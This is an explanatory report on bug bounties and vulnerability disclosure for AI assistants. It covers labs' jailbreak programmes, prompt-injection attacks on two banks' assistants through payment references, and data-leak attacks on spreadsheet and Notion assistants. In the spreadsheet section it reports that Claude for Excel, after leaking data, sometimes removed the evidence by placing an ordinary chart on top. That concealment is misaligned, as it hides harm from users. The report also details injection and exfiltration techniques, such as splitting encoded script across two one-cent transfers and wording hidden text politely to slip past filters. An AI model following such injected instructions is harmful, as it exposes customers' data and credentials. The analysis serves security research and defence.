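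Google bases its rewards on the result of the attack. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 in the AI programme, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's flagship products. The same kind of attack on a standard product earns up to $15,000. Extracting sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either group and up to $10,000 in the remaining products. A leak can therefore qualify even if nothing in the account has changed, which was not the case under the training-data tampering test in Google's earlier criteria, the *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*.

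Anthropic's bounty policy does not mention prompt injection, and a researcher could read it as either covering or excluding such attacks. The software that lets an assistant open files and send messages is code, which is in scope. But prompt injection works through the model's responses, and Anthropic excludes issues with "model content and responses". Anthropic's older *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) also excludes adversarial testing of models.

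In practice, Anthropic has paid for such a report. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes the researcher Aonan Guan's attacks on three tools that work inside GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. One tool came from Anthropic, one from Google and one from GitHub itself, which Microsoft owns. Each read comments and the titles of proposed changes, where an attacker could plant instructions. The attacks put access keys and other secrets at risk, and all three firms paid Guan.

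None of the three published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier. The payments show that the firms considered the findings valid, but anyone still running an older version of one of the tools received no official notice.

### A jailbreak that yields forbidden text

The identity-check jailbreak would earn nothing in any of the labs' standing public programmes. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its safety bounty, and its CVE policy (OpenAI, 2025) excludes both jailbreaks and hallucinations. The 2024 security rules introduced the same exclusion with "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT", which suggests that many people had been sending such reports anyway. Those rules directed researchers to a form for feedback on model behaviour and extended the safe harbour to research on model issues, even though that research was unpaid.

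OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in its ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through a standing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers whose applications are accepted get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the same safeguards as the public one. They look for universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic tests on a set of harmful biological questions, scoring the answers for detail and accuracy. It pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak, more than OpenAI's usual maximum for a critical bug in ChatGPT.

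Anthropic's paid programme would not cover a method for getting advice on bank fraud, however reliable it was. Anthropic asks researchers to e-mail jailbreaks that fall outside the programme, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them.

Anthropic's paid jailbreak programme has much stricter rules on publication than its security bounty. In the bounty, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It also says it will never try to stop them from reporting a similar weakness to another company. Participants in the jailbreak programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. A published method might work on another firm's model, which is a reason for caution, but the rule sets no end date for the secrecy.

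OpenAI's rules on ordinary vulnerabilities are closer to the usual embargo. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation, then agrees a timetable with them. Under its 2024 security rules, it aims to authorise publication within 90 days of the report.

### Why the labs draw the line there

A bug bounty program has to distinguish one bug from another. If an interface leaks data because it lacks a check, a developer can fix it by adding the check, and the firm can reject later reports of the leak as duplicates. Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, which makes sense when a single repair removes them all.

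That rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks. If the underlying cause is that prompts can make a model ignore its instructions, every jailbreak shares it and only the first reporter should be paid. If each successful wording is a separate bug, the number of bugs may be unlimited. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives this difficulty with duplicates as one reason for excluding jailbreaks, along with their limited effect on other users.

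These are good reasons for not paying for every jailbreak, but weaker reasons for keeping all model behaviour out of a bounty, because Anthropic's biological programme addresses most of them. It defines the harm in advance and uses a fixed set of questions to decide whether a method is general enough to matter. It also tests the classifiers that screen for harmful content, which Anthropic can change without retraining the whole model. A bank could use the same design by writing twenty questions that its assistant must never answer, such as how to get a payment past the bank's fraud checks, and paying for any new method that gets answers to most of them.

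Some ordinary software problems are also hard to fix with a single patch. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers keep finding ways to bypass this step. Anthropic is working on a broader fix and warns that it will probably close further reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. The labs therefore already have a way to handle a class of weaknesses together while still taking reports. OpenAI asks that unusual submissions to its safety bounty show a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These criteria are a better test than whether the problem lies in code or in a model.

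### Reports that fit neither channel

One objection to separate channels is that some reports belong in neither, or in both. Suppose a web page contains hidden text that makes an assistant quote the wrong account number for a supplier. The user copies the number into her banking app and pays the attacker. The assistant leaked no data and made no payment; it only wrote a false sentence. A security team might class that as a hallucination, even though an outsider attacked the user and she lost money.

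OpenAI might accept this in its safety bounty, which allows for unlisted harmful actions if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. At Anthropic the report looks like a content problem and would go by e-mail, but the 2025 disclosure policy and the 2026 bounty policy give different addresses. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* adds a form, but it is for universal jailbreaks on biological threats.

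Someone who e-mails a lab about a model problem, outside the security channel, has less assurance of a reply. OpenAI's three-day target for acknowledging reports applies to technical vulnerabilities, and Anthropic makes its promise in its security policies.

Google and OpenAI have both tried to reduce this risk. At Google, a single panel reviews all rewards and pays the highest sum available under either the abuse table or the security table, so a researcher whose finding qualifies for a bounty has no financial reason to describe it as one type rather than the other. At OpenAI, staff from both programmes triage submissions to the safety bounty, which should catch many reports sent to the wrong place. Researchers still have an incentive to argue that their findings are security bugs, however, because OpenAI's security rewards are higher.

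If the channels were merged completely, the security team would have to read every complaint about a rude answer and would take longer to reach a report about leaked data. Shared triage followed by separate repair teams seems a better compromise, as long as someone stays responsible for each report until a team takes it.

### What stays with the fintech

The labs' terms mostly describe problems in their own products. If the payment firm from the earlier example builds its assistant on a lab's model, the lab is responsible for much less of the work.

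The flaw that let the bakery use its key to read the florist's sales records is in the payment firm's server. The provider would repair a similar flaw in its own API, but Anthropic's disclosure policy expressly excludes systems that third parties own or operate. Under the policy, researchers are to follow those parties' disclosure arrangements, which doesn't help much if the payment firm has none.

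Both OpenAI and the payment firm can act on the invoice attack, but OpenAI's safety bounty covers abuse and safety risks in its own products, and the payment firm chose its assistant's permissions. The payment firm should forward the finding to OpenAI and must block the attack without waiting for a reply.

Of all the flaws, those in behaviour are left most completely to the payment firm, because the provider may not even consider the answer wrong. For example, a general-purpose model may be allowed to discuss which funds a person might buy, while the payment firm forbids its assistant to recommend investments. A report that the assistant had broken this rule would mean little to the provider. The payment firm could have a person answer investment questions instead. If the assistant gives the wrong dispute period, the firm could have it copy the figure from an approved document and refuse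 to answer if it finds none.

Another supplier often sits between the model and the firm's data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets assistants connect to other computer systems, and many companies write software for it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security company Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in such software. Developers had fixed the five it had identified publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed in late November. The researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. A fintech that uses one of these connectors needs to know who maintains it, because Anthropic may have no control over the code.

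Researchers also need permission from the fintech, because the lab's safe harbour does not bind the fintech. OpenAI requires anyone testing MCP risks to comply with the terms of the third parties involved.

The payment firm may also learn little about the provider's repairs. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for faults on its own servers, and its public disclosure page lists confirmed CVEs. A company that uses the model only through the API could watch that page and still miss a server-side repair that changed how its assistant behaved. Jailbreaks reported to Anthropic's private programme may stay confidential even after they are fixed. The payment firm can ask for notice of such changes in its contract, but it also needs the periodic retests that Cattell and colleagues propose.

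## Two banks whose AI assistants could be attacked through a payment reference

In 2026, two security firms reported that a bank transfer of a cent or two could carry an attack into the recipient's banking app. The sender can attach a short text to a transfer, usually an invoice number or a note. When the recipient asked the bank's AI assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read that text along with the amounts and dates. At one bank, the text could run as a script in the customer's browser. At the other, it made the assistant show the customer a fake request to confirm her identity.

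Both attacks used indirect prompt injection. As with the invoice attack described earlier, each bank was responsible for the fix, regardless of who made the model.

### A script inside the banking session

*Banking AI XSS* (2026), by the security testing firm Positive Security, describes a flaw in the AI assistant of the firm's own business bank, which it does not name. One of the firm's testers had opened the new assistant to look for a transaction and, out of curiosity, asked it to add a payee with a made-up name. The tester then asked for a payee whose name was a piece of HTML, the code that tells a browser how to lay out a page. The assistant repeated the name in its answer, and the browser treated it as code and tried to load an image instead of showing the characters.

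This was the start of a cross-site scripting (XSS) attack, in which an attacker gets a script to run inside someone else's web page. The browser treats the script as part of the page, so the script can do most of what the page can do. Something at the bank blocked the best-known way of attaching a script to an image, but a less common one from a public list that testers use got through. The tester got a harmless pop-up to appear within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot.

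Positive Security then built a complete attack and ran it against its own account:

1. The assistant repeats the attacker's code in its answer.
2. The browser runs the code as soon as the answer appears, without a click from the customer.
3. The code fetches a longer script from a server that the attacker controls.
4. The script sends requests to the bank as the logged-in customer.
5. The script sends whatever the bank returns to the attacker.

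The testers retrieved only the user's e-mail address, which was enough to prove that the requests worked.

At this stage the attack hardly threatened anyone else, since an attacker would have had to persuade a customer to paste strange text into their own chat. The testers therefore looked for text that a stranger could supply, and tried an invoice first. They made a PDF with white text on a white background and uploaded it, asking the assistant to add the payee named in it. The hidden text gave a payee name that contained the code and politely asked the assistant to quote the name in full, saying that such an odd name needed checking. This request got past what seemed to be a filter against prompt injection, which a blunt order to quote the name was more likely to set off.

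### Why the payment system's character limits did not stop it

An attack through a transfer should have been harder. Euro transfers follow the rules of the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA), which limit a payment reference to 140 characters. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Customer-to-PSP Implementation Guidelines* (2024) list the characters that every bank and customer must be able to handle: unaccented letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks. The list leaves out the equals sign, the double quotation mark and the angle brackets that enclose HTML tags. References also may not contain two slashes in a row, which most full web addresses contain.

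These rules exist for compatibility. The European Payments Council says it cannot require every bank in the area to support every national alphabet, and it lets banks agree among themselves to accept more characters. But the rules also happen to protect ordinary banking websites. If angle brackets never arrive in a reference, a page that copies references straight onto the screen is fairly safe from this kind of attack. Positive Security thought an attack through a reference was highly unlikely to work on a conventional banking page.

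A language model undoes this protection because it can rewrite what it reads. The testers spelled out the forbidden characters using permitted ones and asked the assistant to convert them back. The code was too long for one reference, so they split it across two transfers of one cent each and asked the assistant to join the halves. The forbidden characters first appeared in the assistant's answer, where no check on incoming payments could catch them. Positive Security thinks an attacker might need only one transfer.

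The evidence for this route is weaker than for the invoice. The testers were using a live bank and their company's real account, and they wanted to limit suspicious payments and refusals from the assistant. In their video, the user's own question therefore repeats some of the instructions. Positive Security states in its summary that a customer can trigger the attack merely by asking for the month's transactions. That is plausible, given how well the hidden text in the invoice worked, but the video does not quite demonstrate it.

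### What the bank lacked and what still protected the account

The most important missing safeguard was reliable output encoding. Encoding replaces each character that has a special meaning in HTML with a code that the browser displays as an ordinary character, so an angle bracket appears on the screen instead of being treated as markup. Web developers have long encoded text that users type. An assistant's answer needs the same treatment because it can contain text from anyone. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues common software weaknesses, covers this failure in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which it defines as passing a model's output to other software without properly checking or cleaning it.

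The assistant's answers sometimes came out encoded, more often when the code in them was complicated. Positive Security found that opening with a short, simple image tag seemed to make the rest more likely to come through as live code. This suggests that the encoding depended on the model's behavior rather than on a fixed step in the bank's software. An attacker who can keep trying will get past a safeguard like that.

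A content security policy could have limited the damage. A website sends this set of rules with a page to tell the browser where it may load scripts from and where the page may send data. A strict policy also blocks scripts written into the page itself. Even with the encoding missing, it could have stopped the attack when the code first ran, when it fetched the longer script or when it tried to send data. Positive Security found no policy that prevented any of these steps.

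The only remaining protection for the customer's money was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as an approval on the customer's phone. It would not have protected information the customer could see without that second proof. It might not have stopped a payment either, because a script that controls the page can change what the page displays. The script could describe a fraudulent transfer as a routine security check, and the customer would then have to notice the wrong payee or amount on her phone. Positive Security did not try to make a payment.

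Bank staff may have been exposed too. During the tests, the assistant automatically forwarded one conversation to a human agent. If the agent's software also treated the assistant's answers as code, the script could have run with an employee's access, but the testers did not try this.

### Reported on Monday, fixed on Wednesday

Positive Security wrote to the bank's security address on Monday 13 July 2026 and asked for a short acknowledgement. By 13:57 on Wednesday it had heard nothing, so it sent a reminder. The bank replied nine minutes later and forwarded the report internally. At 16:34 it said the issue should now be fixed. By 17:15 the testers had tried again and found that the answers always seemed to be encoded.

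That is a good result by most standards. The bank was silent at first, but it acknowledged the report within the two to three business days that CISA and its partners suggest. It fixed the flaw about two and a half hours after that.

The bank had at first misunderstood the finding. It called the flaw "reflective" and "scoped only to your user", meaning that nobody could use it to attack other customers or gain higher access inside the bank. In a reflected attack, a website sends back something that the user's browser has just sent to it. The bank's description fitted the tester's original experiment, because a customer who types code into her own chat can attack only herself. But with the invoice or the transfer, a stranger writes the text and the customer only has to ask a question. The bank accepted this after Positive Security explained further.

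This mistake is easy to make with AI assistants. Staff who triage a report naturally look at who typed the question, but they also need to ask who wrote everything else the assistant read. The researcher can help by showing how a stranger would deliver the attack. A minimal demonstration is usually good practice in a disclosure report, but here a pop-up in the tester's own chat would have supported the bank's mistaken view, because it would have left out the invoice and the transfer that made the flaw serious.

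How much the quick retest proves depends on what the bank changed. If its developers added encoding to the software that displays the answers, a few encoded answers are good evidence of a fix, because that software should treat every answer alike. If they only instructed the model to encode its answers, a few encoded answers prove little, because the model had sometimes encoded them before. Positive Security does not describe the change and says only that answers "seemingly" always come out encoded.

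Positive Security published its findings on 10 August, 28 days after reporting the flaw and 26 days after the fix. Customers had no update to install in the meantime. The firm released its attack text and videos so that other testers can learn the technique, but withheld the bank's name. The bank's customers therefore cannot tell from the published account that the flaw affected their bank. Positive Security says that the flaw was easy to find, but that only someone with a particular kind of business account could have looked for it. It encourages other testers to examine the assistants they already have access to.

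### A phishing message from the bank's own assistant

The other finding came from work done with the bank. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, published on 29 April 2026, Thomas Vissers and Tim Van hamme described an attack on the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme lead Blue41, a firm that grew out of a research group at the Belgian university KU Leuven. Bunq (2025) calls its assistant Finn and says it answered millions of questions in its first two years.

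The attacker sends a customer €0.02 and puts instructions for the model in the payment description. When the customer later asks the assistant for her recent transactions, the bank's software fetches the records, including the attacker's, and gives them to the model. In Blue41's demonstration, the model followed the instructions and showed the customer what looked like a request from the bank to confirm her identity again. The danger was that she would comply and give her login details to the attacker. No script ran, and the assistant moved no money.

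Such a message is more convincing than a phishing e-mail, because it appears inside the bank's own app and can mention real transactions. Bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) suggests that customers may also trust an assistant more when a bank built it, though this is a bank's own publicity. The German banking association has warned the public about this sort of manipulation in Dang's *Prompt Injection*, which explains that hidden instructions can make an AI system send people to fake websites or ask for sensitive information. Customers will find that warning harder to act on when the request seems to come from their bank.

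The severity of the attack is open to dispute. Vissers posted the case study on the forum Hacker News in June, where one reader pointed out that the victim has to receive money from a stranger, ask the assistant about it and then click a link. In *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*, Vissers (posting as tvissers, 2026) agreed that this was not a one-click account takeover. But he replied that the victim need not ask about the attacker's transfer, because any question that makes the assistant fetch recent transactions is enough. Another reader observed that the transfer identifies the account it came from, which is a drawback for a criminal without a stolen or borrowed account.

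These obstacles matter less than the low price of an attempt, because an attack that fails nearly every time can still be worth trying. Ten thousand transfers of €0.02 cost €200. If one recipient in twenty asks the assistant a suitable question in time, and one in fifty of those gives away their details, the attacker gets the details of ten people. These rates are invented, and a bank might well notice ten thousand tiny payments from one account.

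SEPA's character limits were even less of an obstacle here, because plain-language instructions need no forbidden characters. One reader in the Hacker News discussion counted 132 characters in Blue41's example and sent the same text between two of their own accounts without trouble.

### Why the filters missed it

Bunq already had filters, which Blue41 calls guardrails. According to Vissers and Van hamme, these detected a crude injection with high confidence, but a more careful one was hard to tell apart from ordinary transaction data and did not need a familiar phrase such as an order to ignore previous instructions.

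The problem was examining the payment description on its own, which gives a filter little evidence of an attack. People write many different things in payment descriptions, and a few words about confirming an account are harmless when a customer reads them next to a stranger's name. They become dangerous when the assistant treats them as an instruction and repeats the request in the bank's name.

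A stricter filter would wrongly flag more legitimate payments. If a bank handled five million incoming transfers a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the assistant could not read the descriptions of 5,000 legitimate payments every day. Attackers could still reword their text until it passed, testing it on their own accounts.

### The repairs that Blue41 and Bunq discussed

Blue41 lists four remedies that it discussed with Bunq, and they differ a good deal in how much they can guarantee.

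The assistant does not need to read a transaction description unless the customer's question requires it. For a simple list of recent payments, readers on Hacker News suggested giving the model only a placeholder, which the app would replace with the real description on the customer's screen. The model would then never see the attacker's words. This does not work for every question, because an assistant asked to find last month's business meals may need to read the descriptions.

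Developers can mark the retrieved text as data and train or instruct the model not to follow instructions in it. This makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

Ordinary software can remove every link that does not lead to the bank's own website, whatever the model writes. This reliably keeps customers from clicking through to a fake login page, but an attacker could still have the assistant display a phone number or tell the customer to type in a web address.

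Blue41 sells the last remedy, monitoring. Monitoring records how an assistant normally behaves and looks for departures, such as an answer that contains an outside web address or leaves out information it would usually include. Blue41 argues that this is necessary because nobody can anticipate every attack. The argument is reasonable, and people with no commercial interest in monitoring also recommend it. But the case study does not report a test of whether monitoring would have caught this attack before a customer saw the message, or how many false alarms it would have raised.

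Blue41 says that it and Bunq checked together that Bunq's measures had "effectively resolved the vulnerability". It does not say which of the measures Bunq adopted, how many variations of the attack the two firms tried afterwards, or when any of this happened. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained on Hacker News that the article left out the fix. The omission matters because Bunq closed this route if it stopped giving the descriptions to the model, but if it relied mainly on better filters and clearer markings, someone may find another wording that works.

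There is little reason to doubt that the attack worked, since the mechanism is well understood and the bank took part in the testing. The evidence that the problem is resolved is much weaker.

### The page that stopped naming Bunq

The April version of the case study named Bunq in its title and opening sentence. On 11 June, the day after Vissers posted it on Hacker News, readers found that the link led to Blue41's home page instead. Several asked why, but nobody had answered them in the discussion by 13 June.

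By 1 August Blue41's site had a version that described the customer as "a leading European bank". The account of the attack is otherwise much the same, although the transfer is now €0.01 in one caption and still €0.02 in the text. Blue41 gives no reason in this version for removing the name, and does not mention an earlier one. On 4 December the Blue41 home page still displayed Bunq's name among those of several well-known organisations, without connecting it to the case.

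The current version no longer identifies the bank that had the flaw, but anyone who finds an archived copy of the original can still learn which bank it was.

### One flaw closed, the other reduced

The repairs differ because browsers and language models process text differently. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that conventional injection attacks succeed when software treats data as instructions. The fix for cross-site scripting enforces a distinction between the two that the browser already makes. Once the unnamed bank's software encodes an answer correctly, the browser displays the attacker's code as text, however the attacker wrote it.

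A language model has no such distinction, so David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection and should focus on making it less likely and less harmful. He is sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, and he warns readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Blue41 does not claim to stop it, and says that no single control solves the problem.

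By this reasoning, the unnamed bank fixed the cross-site scripting flaw but probably not the underlying weakness. Hidden text in an invoice may still influence what its assistant tells a customer, and could perhaps produce a phishing message like the one at Bunq. Positive Security does not report testing for that. Bunq's flaw was the underlying weakness itself, so Bunq had no fix equivalent to encoding. It could keep attackers' text away from the model in some situations and limit what the assistant displayed in others.

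The number of other banks in the same position is hard to estimate. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. But that figure includes tools that only employees use, and Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said most current uses involve limited autonomy. Even an assistant that can only read transactions can still mislead a customer, as the one at Bunq did.

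For assistants that can also act, for instance by adding payees or starting payments, David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. A bank would not let a stranger who had sent a customer two cents add a payee to her account, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's payment reference should not be able to add one either. Applied strictly, the rule would also prevent the assistant from reading an invoice and setting up the payment, which is one of the more useful things it can do. The bank could instead let the assistant fill in an ordinary payment form and have the customer check the name, account number and amount before the payment goes through.

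## Four vendors' responses to data leaks through AI assistants

Between November 2025 and May 2026, the security firm PromptArmor found similar data leaks in four AI assistants. The first was Anthropic's Claude for Excel, followed by the assistants in Notion, an application where companies keep documents and databases, and Ramp Sheets, a spreadsheet from the corporate-finance fintech Ramp. The last was OpenAI's ChatGPT for Google Sheets.

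All four vendors changed their products, and the changes seldom took long to make. Ramp took 23 days to answer the report and another two to fix the flaw. OpenAI and Notion acted only after PromptArmor had published.

### How a picture carries data out

Suppose an analyst has a confidential financial model open and imports a table of industry growth rates from a website. As in the invoice attack, the table contains hidden instructions. When the analyst asks the assistant to compare her company with the industry, the assistant follows the instructions and adds an element to her sheet that loads a picture from the attacker's server. It puts her confidential figures at the end of the picture's web address. When the spreadsheet requests the picture, the attacker reads the figures in the server's log. The picture can be a single white pixel, so the analyst may notice nothing.

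This way of leaking data is old. Willison (2017) passed on a warning that a formula in an imported file could silently send the rest of a sheet to an outside address. In that attack, the file had to contain the formula, so a program could look for it. Here the file contains only text, and the assistant writes the formula. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* points out that the controls companies built against malicious macros (small programs inside office files) don't apply to text in a cell.

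Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) lists three conditions for such a leak, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the assistant can read private data, it reads text that an attacker can control, and it can send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak. A spreadsheet assistant needs to read the user's model and imported data to be of much use, so its ability to send data out is usually the easiest condition to remove.

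The attack on ChatGPT for Google Sheets used a more powerful method of extracting data. According to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the hidden text made the assistant run a script from the attacker's server with the permissions the user had given the extension, so the script could reach beyond the open file. It followed a link in the stolen data to a budget spreadsheet and continued until it had copied 12 workbooks. Pressing "stop" in the ChatGPT sidebar did not stop the script. Such a script could also cover the sidebar with an imitation that asked for the user's login details.

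### The response times

The table counts days from PromptArmor's report to each vendor.

| Product | First reply | Fix or mitigation | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp Sheets | Day 23 | Day 25 | Day 69 |
| Claude for Excel | Not stated | Day 6 at the latest | Not stated |
| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | Automated reply on day 0; nothing further before publication | After publication | Day 19 |
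| Notion AI | Day 0, but closed as "not applicable" on day 5 | Day 14 | Day 14 |

The Claude row is the least certain. PromptArmor's *CellShock* dates the attack to 18 November 2025 and a retest that found a new warning to 24 November. It does not state when or how Anthropic learned of the problem. The six days are therefore an upper limit, and the case may not have involved a private report followed by an agreed wait.

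Ramp's publication date, 29 April, comes from AI Productivity's *Ramp's AI Spreadsheet Feature Can Be Tricked Into Leaking Your Financial Data* (2026).

Almost all the other dates come from PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of the AI products that companies buy, advertises it at the end of its articles, and so benefits when vendors look careless. PromptArmor also chose which cases to publish, so these four are a poor guide to how the vendors usually treat reports. Still, its accounts include details that help the vendors, such as Ramp's explanation for the delay and a correction in Notion's favour. OpenAI has publicly confirmed the most embarrassing part of its case.

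### Where the reports got stuck

PromptArmor wrote to Ramp's security address on 19 February 2026 and sent reminders on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026), Ramp explained that the report had arrived while the company was switching disclosure programmes. On 16 March, Ramp wrote that it had resolved the issue at about noon that day.

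The explanation is plausible, and Eurostar, the train operator, lost a report during a similar change. But a firm knows in advance when it will change programmes, and it can keep someone reading the old address until the new arrangement works. Ramp had introduced Sheets as "an experiment from a small team", which might excuse minor flaws in the product but not three weeks without a reply from the company's security address. CISA and its partners suggest replying within two to three business days.

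PromptArmor e-mailed its report to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and immediately got an automated reply about the intended reporting channel. PromptArmor answered the same day that it preferred e-mail, followed up on 12 and 18 May, and published on 27 May without having heard from a person.

A member of OpenAI's security team then wrote on Hacker News that the report had "slipped through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". The comment does not specify what failed. OpenAI's staff may have been watching a bounty platform while PromptArmor's messages went to a mailbox that nobody triaged. Scope was probably not the obstacle, because since March OpenAI's safety bounty had covered hidden instructions that send data out.

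Of the four vendors, Notion looks best on response time. Notion (2025) accepts reports only through the bounty platform HackerOne, so PromptArmor submitted its report there on 24 December 2025. PromptArmor received an acknowledgement and a request for a different write-up that day, and supplied the new version at once. The report was closed as "not applicable" on 29 December.

Notion's HackerOne policy was adequate, but someone misapplied it to PromptArmor's report. The policy accepts prompt injection when the reporter can show a security impact, and its example is data leaking out of the workspace, which PromptArmor had shown. Eight days before the report, Notion had also added a line accepting attacks that use obfuscated or invisible characters, if they have such an impact. Tracking response times alone would not have revealed the mistake, because Notion met its targets of three business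 days for a first response and ten for triage.

PromptArmor wrote in an update to *Notion AI* that HackerOne's team seemed to have triaged the report before it reached Notion, so whoever closed it apparently didn't work for Notion. PromptArmor gives no reason for the closure. The policy also excludes prompts that only evoke inappropriate answers and issues that require "unlikely user interaction", and someone working through a queue of reports could mistake a prompt injection for either. Anthropic has made a similar mistake. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025), the company admitted that it should not have closed a report about files leaking through Claude.

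A researcher who disagrees with the closure of a report has little recourse at Notion. Under its policy, Notion directs her to HackerOne's mediation service and will not review closed reports at its own security address "under any circumstances". HackerOne therefore handles appeals against its own triage decisions. PromptArmor's timeline does not mention mediation. A firm that outsources triage could catch mistaken closures with little effort if one of its own engineers read every closed report in which the researcher claims that data left the system.

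### Approvals that did not protect the user

PromptArmor found that Ramp's assistant inserted the harmful formula without asking the user. The other three products had some form of approval step, and the attacks got past each in a different way.

Before PromptArmor's finding, Anthropic's *Claude for Excel* warned that hidden instructions in a spreadsheet could make Claude send financial data to an outside address, and told users that they could approve each of Claude's actions. In PromptArmor's demonstration, Claude did ask for permission to set a range of cells, but the request was labelled "Add visualization" and didn't show the formula or the address in it. The user had just asked for a visualization, so she had good reason to agree.

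Excel warns users about workbooks that connect to the internet, but PromptArmor lists at least five situations in which the warnings do not appear. One is when the user created the workbook on their own computer, so an analyst building a new model is likely to see no warning. In some of the tests, Claude also removed the evidence after the data had leaked. It checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated the missing picture as an error, and put an ordinary chart on top.

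In September 2025 another security firm, CodeIntegrity, showed that Notion's assistant could leak client data through its web search tool. Notion responded by requiring users to approve suspicious links before the assistant opened them, according to The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). This did not stop PromptArmor's attack three months later, in which the hidden text was in a job applicant's CV and the user had asked the assistant to update a hiring tracker. Notion warned her about the outside address and asked whether she trusted it, but it had already saved the edit and her browser had already requested the picture, so refusing made no difference. The leaked document contained salary expectations and comments on candidates.

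Notion uses a language model to scan uploaded files for malicious instructions. PromptArmor did not focus on bypassing this scan, so its demonstration leaves that step untested. It argues that an attacker could get the model to classify a malicious file as safe, or put the instructions on a web page, which Notion does not appear to scan. Both are plausible, but the evidence for the leak itself is stronger than the evidence that an attacker could easily get a malicious file into Notion.

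ChatGPT for Google Sheets had a setting that let users require approval before ChatGPT edited a workbook, but the attack worked even with that setting on. One Hacker News reader suggested that this was because running a script isn't an edit, although a script that can read files and contact the internet needs approval at least as much as an edit does.

Another reader objected that the attacker had manipulated the user and not the model, because the user in the demonstration had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. The objection has some force, since asking an assistant to follow a stranger's instructions is riskier than asking it to summarize them. But the user wanted to update a financial model and had asked to approve edits. She could hardly have known that following the workflow would mean running a stranger's code, especially since, according to PromptArmor,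 OpenAI's documentation did not mention that the assistant could run such scripts. The attack on Ramp worked without a request to follow instructions. The user only had to ask for a comparison of their model with the imported figures.

### What the vendors changed

OpenAI removed the assistant's ability to write Apps Script, the language for automating Google's office applications, and said this "should eliminate the risk" to users of the product. This is the easiest of the four changes to have confidence in, because it does not depend on the model detecting an attack or on the user reading a warning. However, honest users lose a feature. OpenAI described the removal as an immediate step and said it was re-evaluating how it isolates such scripts and reviewing similar functions in its other products.

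Anthropic kept the feature and improved the approval step. Claude for Excel now shows a red warning when it is about to insert a formula that can contact an outside server. The warning displays the whole formula, which gives an attentive user a chance to stop the leak. But when PromptArmor retested the product on 24 November, the warning did not always appear. PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. The warning also failed to display certain invisible characters, so a formula could still carry data that the user couldn't see.

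Anthropic had also changed the default model to Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted the hidden instructions much better, but the older Sonnet 4.5 was still available and still followed them. It would have been misleading to report the flaw simply as "fixed", because the retest gave three different results for one product, depending on which model the user had selected, whether the warning appeared and whether all of it was visible.

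Five months later, PromptArmor's article on Ramp presented the new warning as Anthropic's remedy and did not mention the gaps. Anthropic may have closed them by then. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* says that a confirmation pop-up appears whenever Claude uses a function on its list of risky ones, which would fix the missing warnings if it works as described. The list puts the function that fetches pictures under "File system access" rather than external data, so a reader checking which functions can contact the internet could easily miss it.

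In October 2026, Anthropic was still telling users to open only trusted spreadsheets. The advice is honest but hard to follow in finance, where analysts constantly import market data and receive files from clients. The help page includes vendor files and data imports among its examples of untrusted material, so a company that followed the advice literally could not use the assistant for much of the work it was bought to do.

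On the night of 7 January 2026, Notion released a fix to customers for the AI edits it had been saving before approval. PromptArmor had also found that the assistant in Notion Mail could leak data through images in draft e-mails, although that assistant had access to less. The January update does not mention the e-mail problem, so its status is unclear. PromptArmor recommended that Notion block external images in both places and adopt a strict content security policy.

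PromptArmor reports that Ramp considered the issue resolved but does not describe the repair. As with Bunq's repair, outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked the route by which data leaked or only made the assistant harder to mislead.

PromptArmor describes a retest only for Claude, which showed that the fix was incomplete. The other three fixes may be complete, but customers have only the vendors' assurances.

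### Publishing before a fix

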